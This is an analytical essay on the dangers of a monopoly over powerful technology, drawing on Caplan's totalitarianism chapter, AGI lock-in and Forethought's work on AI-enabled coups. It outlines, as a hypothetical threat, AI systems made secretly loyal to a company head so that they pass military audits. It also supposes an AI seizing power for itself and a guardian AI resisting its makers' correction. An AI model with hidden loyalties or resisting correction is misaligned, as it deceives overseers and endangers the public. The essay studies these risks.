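The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of totalitarianism in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A totalitarian state concentrates power in very few hands and forces people to subordinate their whole lives to it. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, such states killed over 100 million people in less than a century.

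In extracts posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

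He answers that a regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last one did. But a regime with freer and richer rivals has to let its rising officials learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. Officials who see how people live elsewhere tend to stop believing in the regime. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative.

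Longer lives for its leaders would also help a regime last. Suppose each leader rules for 20 years, and each change of leader has a 95 per cent chance of leaving the system intact. The system then has about a 77 per cent chance of lasting a century, but about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If medicine let each leader rule for a century, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 60 per cent.

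Tyrannies also fall when their own people desert them. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. Better surveillance could help a regime identify disloyal officers before they find one another. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, citing Caplan's chapter, adds that a regime might use behavioural engineering to control what its citizens do.

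A regime that abused its monopoly might be incompetent in many ways and still be able to keep power. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* points out that communist governments gave people little reason to make good consumer products but rewarded good work in the army, the secret police and the border guard. A regime needs those services to stay in power.

Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In Econlib (2008) he warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might lead people to set up a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also doubted that AI or nanotechnology endangered his readers more than air travel did. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone will weigh the risks of disaster and world government differently.

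A tyranny that permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential would itself be an existential catastrophe, so any estimate of a monopoly's effect on existential risk should include the risk of tyranny. If a monopoly cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent but brought a 15 per cent risk of such a tyranny, the total risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

A reader of the 2005 extracts thought some kind of world government was inevitable, and wanted people to plan a democratic one before an empire emerged by accident. Its institutions would balance one another, and it would have police but no army for a despot to take over and no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another reader answered that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan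 Case against World Government* also objects that people could not leave, and adds that voters, who already know too little about their national governments, would know even less about a world government.

The leaders of a world government that exists to stop secret projects could always claim an emergency, because nobody can prove that no hidden laboratories remain. The first reader's point about enemies is therefore a good one for an ordinary world government but fails for this kind.

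### Making a regime last

Caplan's tyrants still have to find loyal successors. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove even this difficulty. They think an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It would have to do three things:

1. It would preserve its goals. A written constitution is short, and later judges can reinterpret it. An institution could instead store whole digital minds that understood what the founders meant, in many copies, and repair any damaged copy from the others.
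2. It would apply the goals to new situations. AI officials would do the work, consult the stored minds in hard cases, and reset any official whose aims had drifted.
3. It would prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It would need economic and military dominance, with its computers spread widely enough to survive natural disasters.

Accurate storage is the easiest part and needs no AI. Suppose an archive keeps ten copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies annually. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^30. A war or an order from the ruler could still destroy all ten together, so the archive's safety depends on the regime that guards it.

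Applying the goals does require uploads or AI about as capable as people. It also requires a solution to alignment, because officials with subtly wrong aims would preserve the wrong thing just as faithfully. For the third task, the institution would need a huge loyal workforce and would first have to gain dominance over others.

An owner of molecular factories and nothing else could therefore conquer the world but not hold it for long. The owner's police and officials would still be human, and would grow old, quarrel and change their minds. This would make the monopoly less dangerous as a tyranny, but also less likely to keep a ban in force for as long as the world needed it.

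Finnveden and his colleagues argue that lock-in is possible, but leave open whether anyone would choose it. Nobody can test a forecast about millions of years. The stored minds might disagree about a situation none of them had imagined, and a regime unable to change its goals might be unable to correct a fatal mistake. But even a tyranny that lasted a few centuries would be a disaster, and these methods would help one last that long.

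### Taking power without helpers

Decent people might set up a monopoly and then lose control of it to somebody worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a state. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders. If AI systems do those jobs, a ruler may need hardly any human support.

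Some of these systems might be openly loyal to one person. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis an army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do with an illegal order. Other systems might have a hidden loyalty, which could spread like this:

1. The head of a leading AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow instructions.
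2. The head tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no human employee is left to notice.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successors.
4. The army tests the company's systems, finds nothing wrong and installs them in its weapons.
5. The head orders the weapons to take over the government.

A small group might also have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and could use it to hack an army's robots or to secretly design and build its own robot force. The group would not need to match the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening.

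Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. The calculation assumes that AI will by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain. In April 2025, Forethought thought that a coup that relied on AI would need systems far more capable than any then available.

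Anyone preparing a pivotal act with a limited general AI would deliberately create most of these conditions. The team would be small and secretive, and it would rely for much of its work on AI that nobody else had. Forethought recommends that governments avoid concentrating AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a pivotal act believe this concentration is necessary, so the recommendation does not rule out their plan, but it does mean they should explain publicly how they would prevent a coup from within the project.

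A coup in the leading country could give the plotters control of the whole world if that country was far enough ahead, but they might not keep it. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that people who seize power with AI have to trust it completely, because they can't easily use humans to check it. If its goals were wrong, it could then take power for itself. Shulman's loyal uploaded officers would pose a similar danger if their testers had misjudged them.

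The spread of AI would make a monopoly harder to keep but would not necessarily prevent coups. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos spreads, it would take fewer people to disrupt a state at a critical moment, and they would not need overwhelming force. A world police force with one central command would be an especially attractive target, since no rival force would be left to oppose whoever captured it.

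### When the most mistaken group decides

Even well-meaning groups can be dangerous if several of them can each act alone. Suppose that melting the world's AI chips would do more harm than good, with a true value of −10 on some scale. Five well-meaning groups study the plan and estimate its value at −25, −20, −10, −5 and +10. The average estimate is correct, and four groups would leave the chips alone. But the fifth expects a benefit and goes ahead, so the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

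When several groups can each act alone, the chance that at least one mistakes a harmful act for a good one rises with the number of groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is 10 per cent with one group, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Groups that read the same essays and hire from the same circle will often be wrong together. This makes it less likely that any of them is mistaken, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

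With five groups, the decision rule matters a great deal. The table also assumes that each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good act.

| Rule for five groups | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Three must agree | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All five must agree | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

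Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others think. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, a group that is alone in wanting to act should ask what the others have noticed that it has missed.

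Groups that take this into account can protect themselves. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict all agents. If a group knows that others could have acted but did not, it can demand much stronger evidence before it acts. But it has to know that the others exist and have considered the question. Each group working in secret might believe it was the only one.

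*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the argument to hold people back from acting without society's consent. The bottom row of the table partly supports this objection, since requiring everyone to agree blocks many good acts. A person who publishes an unpopular discovery does not need permission, and others can answer or ignore it. But the case for conformity is much stronger when nobody can undo the act.

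A successful monopoly would end the curse, since only one group could then act. But that group would be the one among the candidates most convinced of its own fitness to control everyone else. Critch warns that intending a pivotal act drives away cautious colleagues, which would make this selection worse.

### Who could enforce the safeguards

MIRI's criteria for an adequate project, which include trustworthy leadership and secrecy about research, are meant to give the power to people who will use it well. Before the project succeeds, funders can withhold money if it doesn't meet the criteria, and researchers can refuse to join. Afterwards, only the project's own staff can enforce the criteria, and only if the leaders still need them. The criteria also conflict, because the secrecy that protects dangerous research from theft makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether the leaders deserve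 their trust.

Shared control would mean that abuse required the cooperation of several people. Forethought proposes that no one should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy AI from several independent developers. The other holders of power enforce this arrangement, so each must keep something the rest cannot take, such as its own forces or an essential part of the technology. If a factory imports a vital component, the supplier can stop production by withholding it, but nobody could stop Yudkowsky's self-supplying factory this way.

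Shared control also has drawbacks. The partners could block each other in an emergency, as the United States and China could under MIRI's draft treaty. They could also agree to exploit everyone without a share, and excluded countries would have no more protection than under a single ruler.

Setting an expiry date on exceptional power is an old remedy for its abuse. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and no institution in Rome had the force to make him leave. Some senators killed him, but this did not restore the Republic.

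Engineers could build an expiry date into the technology. If the machines needed Drexler's artificial vitamin and an independent body controlled the supply, that body could cut it off and let the machines run down. The owner would have a strong incentive to design machines that didn't need the vitamin, so the body would need inspectors in the owner's factories and some way to act on what they found.

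The date for giving up the monopoly is hard to choose. If it comes before researchers have solved alignment, the acute risk period starts again. A ruler who can extend it will also control most of the information about whether the danger has passed. The ruler's power could lapse unless an elected assembly renewed it, but the assembly would have to be able to enforce a refusal.

A ruler might also be afraid to give up power, because former subjects might want revenge for decades of raids and arrests, and the next government could break a promise of amnesty. Handing the technology to a single successor would preserve the monopoly, while giving it to several might restart the race. Even if the ruler destroyed the machines, some people would still know how to build them.

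Outside auditors could discover abuse early. To look for secret loyalties, they would need access to an AI's internal workings, its training data, and ideally its code and full change history. Forethought warns that auditors may still miss a secret loyalty if the project they are checking has much better AI than they do. Auditors also cannot compel anyone. A court can act when they report a company's crime, but it could not enforce a ruling against a party that nobody could resist.

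Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it still expects them to help, for three reasons. A government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service alone, other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and many potential usurpers would take power only if it were easy. The first two reasons assume that somebody else is still strong enough to object, but a monopoly with enough coercive power to stop every rival project would leave nobody that strong. The third applies before anyone has the power, which is also when people have most reason to agree on limits, because nobody yet knows who will rule.

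A safeguard built into the AI might still work after everyone else had lost the ability to resist. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties. An AI workforce that refused illegal orders would restrain its owner much as the Soviet troops restrained the plotters in 1991. It would also have to refuse to help build a more obedient replacement. In a constitutional crisis, it might have to decide which of two authorities was acting legally.

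The methods in *AGI and Lock-In* could in principle make a guardian's duty to retire as permanent as they could make a tyrant's goals. But people would have to trust an AI to overrule its owners and to judge correctly when to do so. If its makers had given it the wrong instructions, it might resist their attempts to correct the mistake. People could rely on such an AI only if they had already solved much of the alignment problem that the guardian was supposed to give them time to solve.
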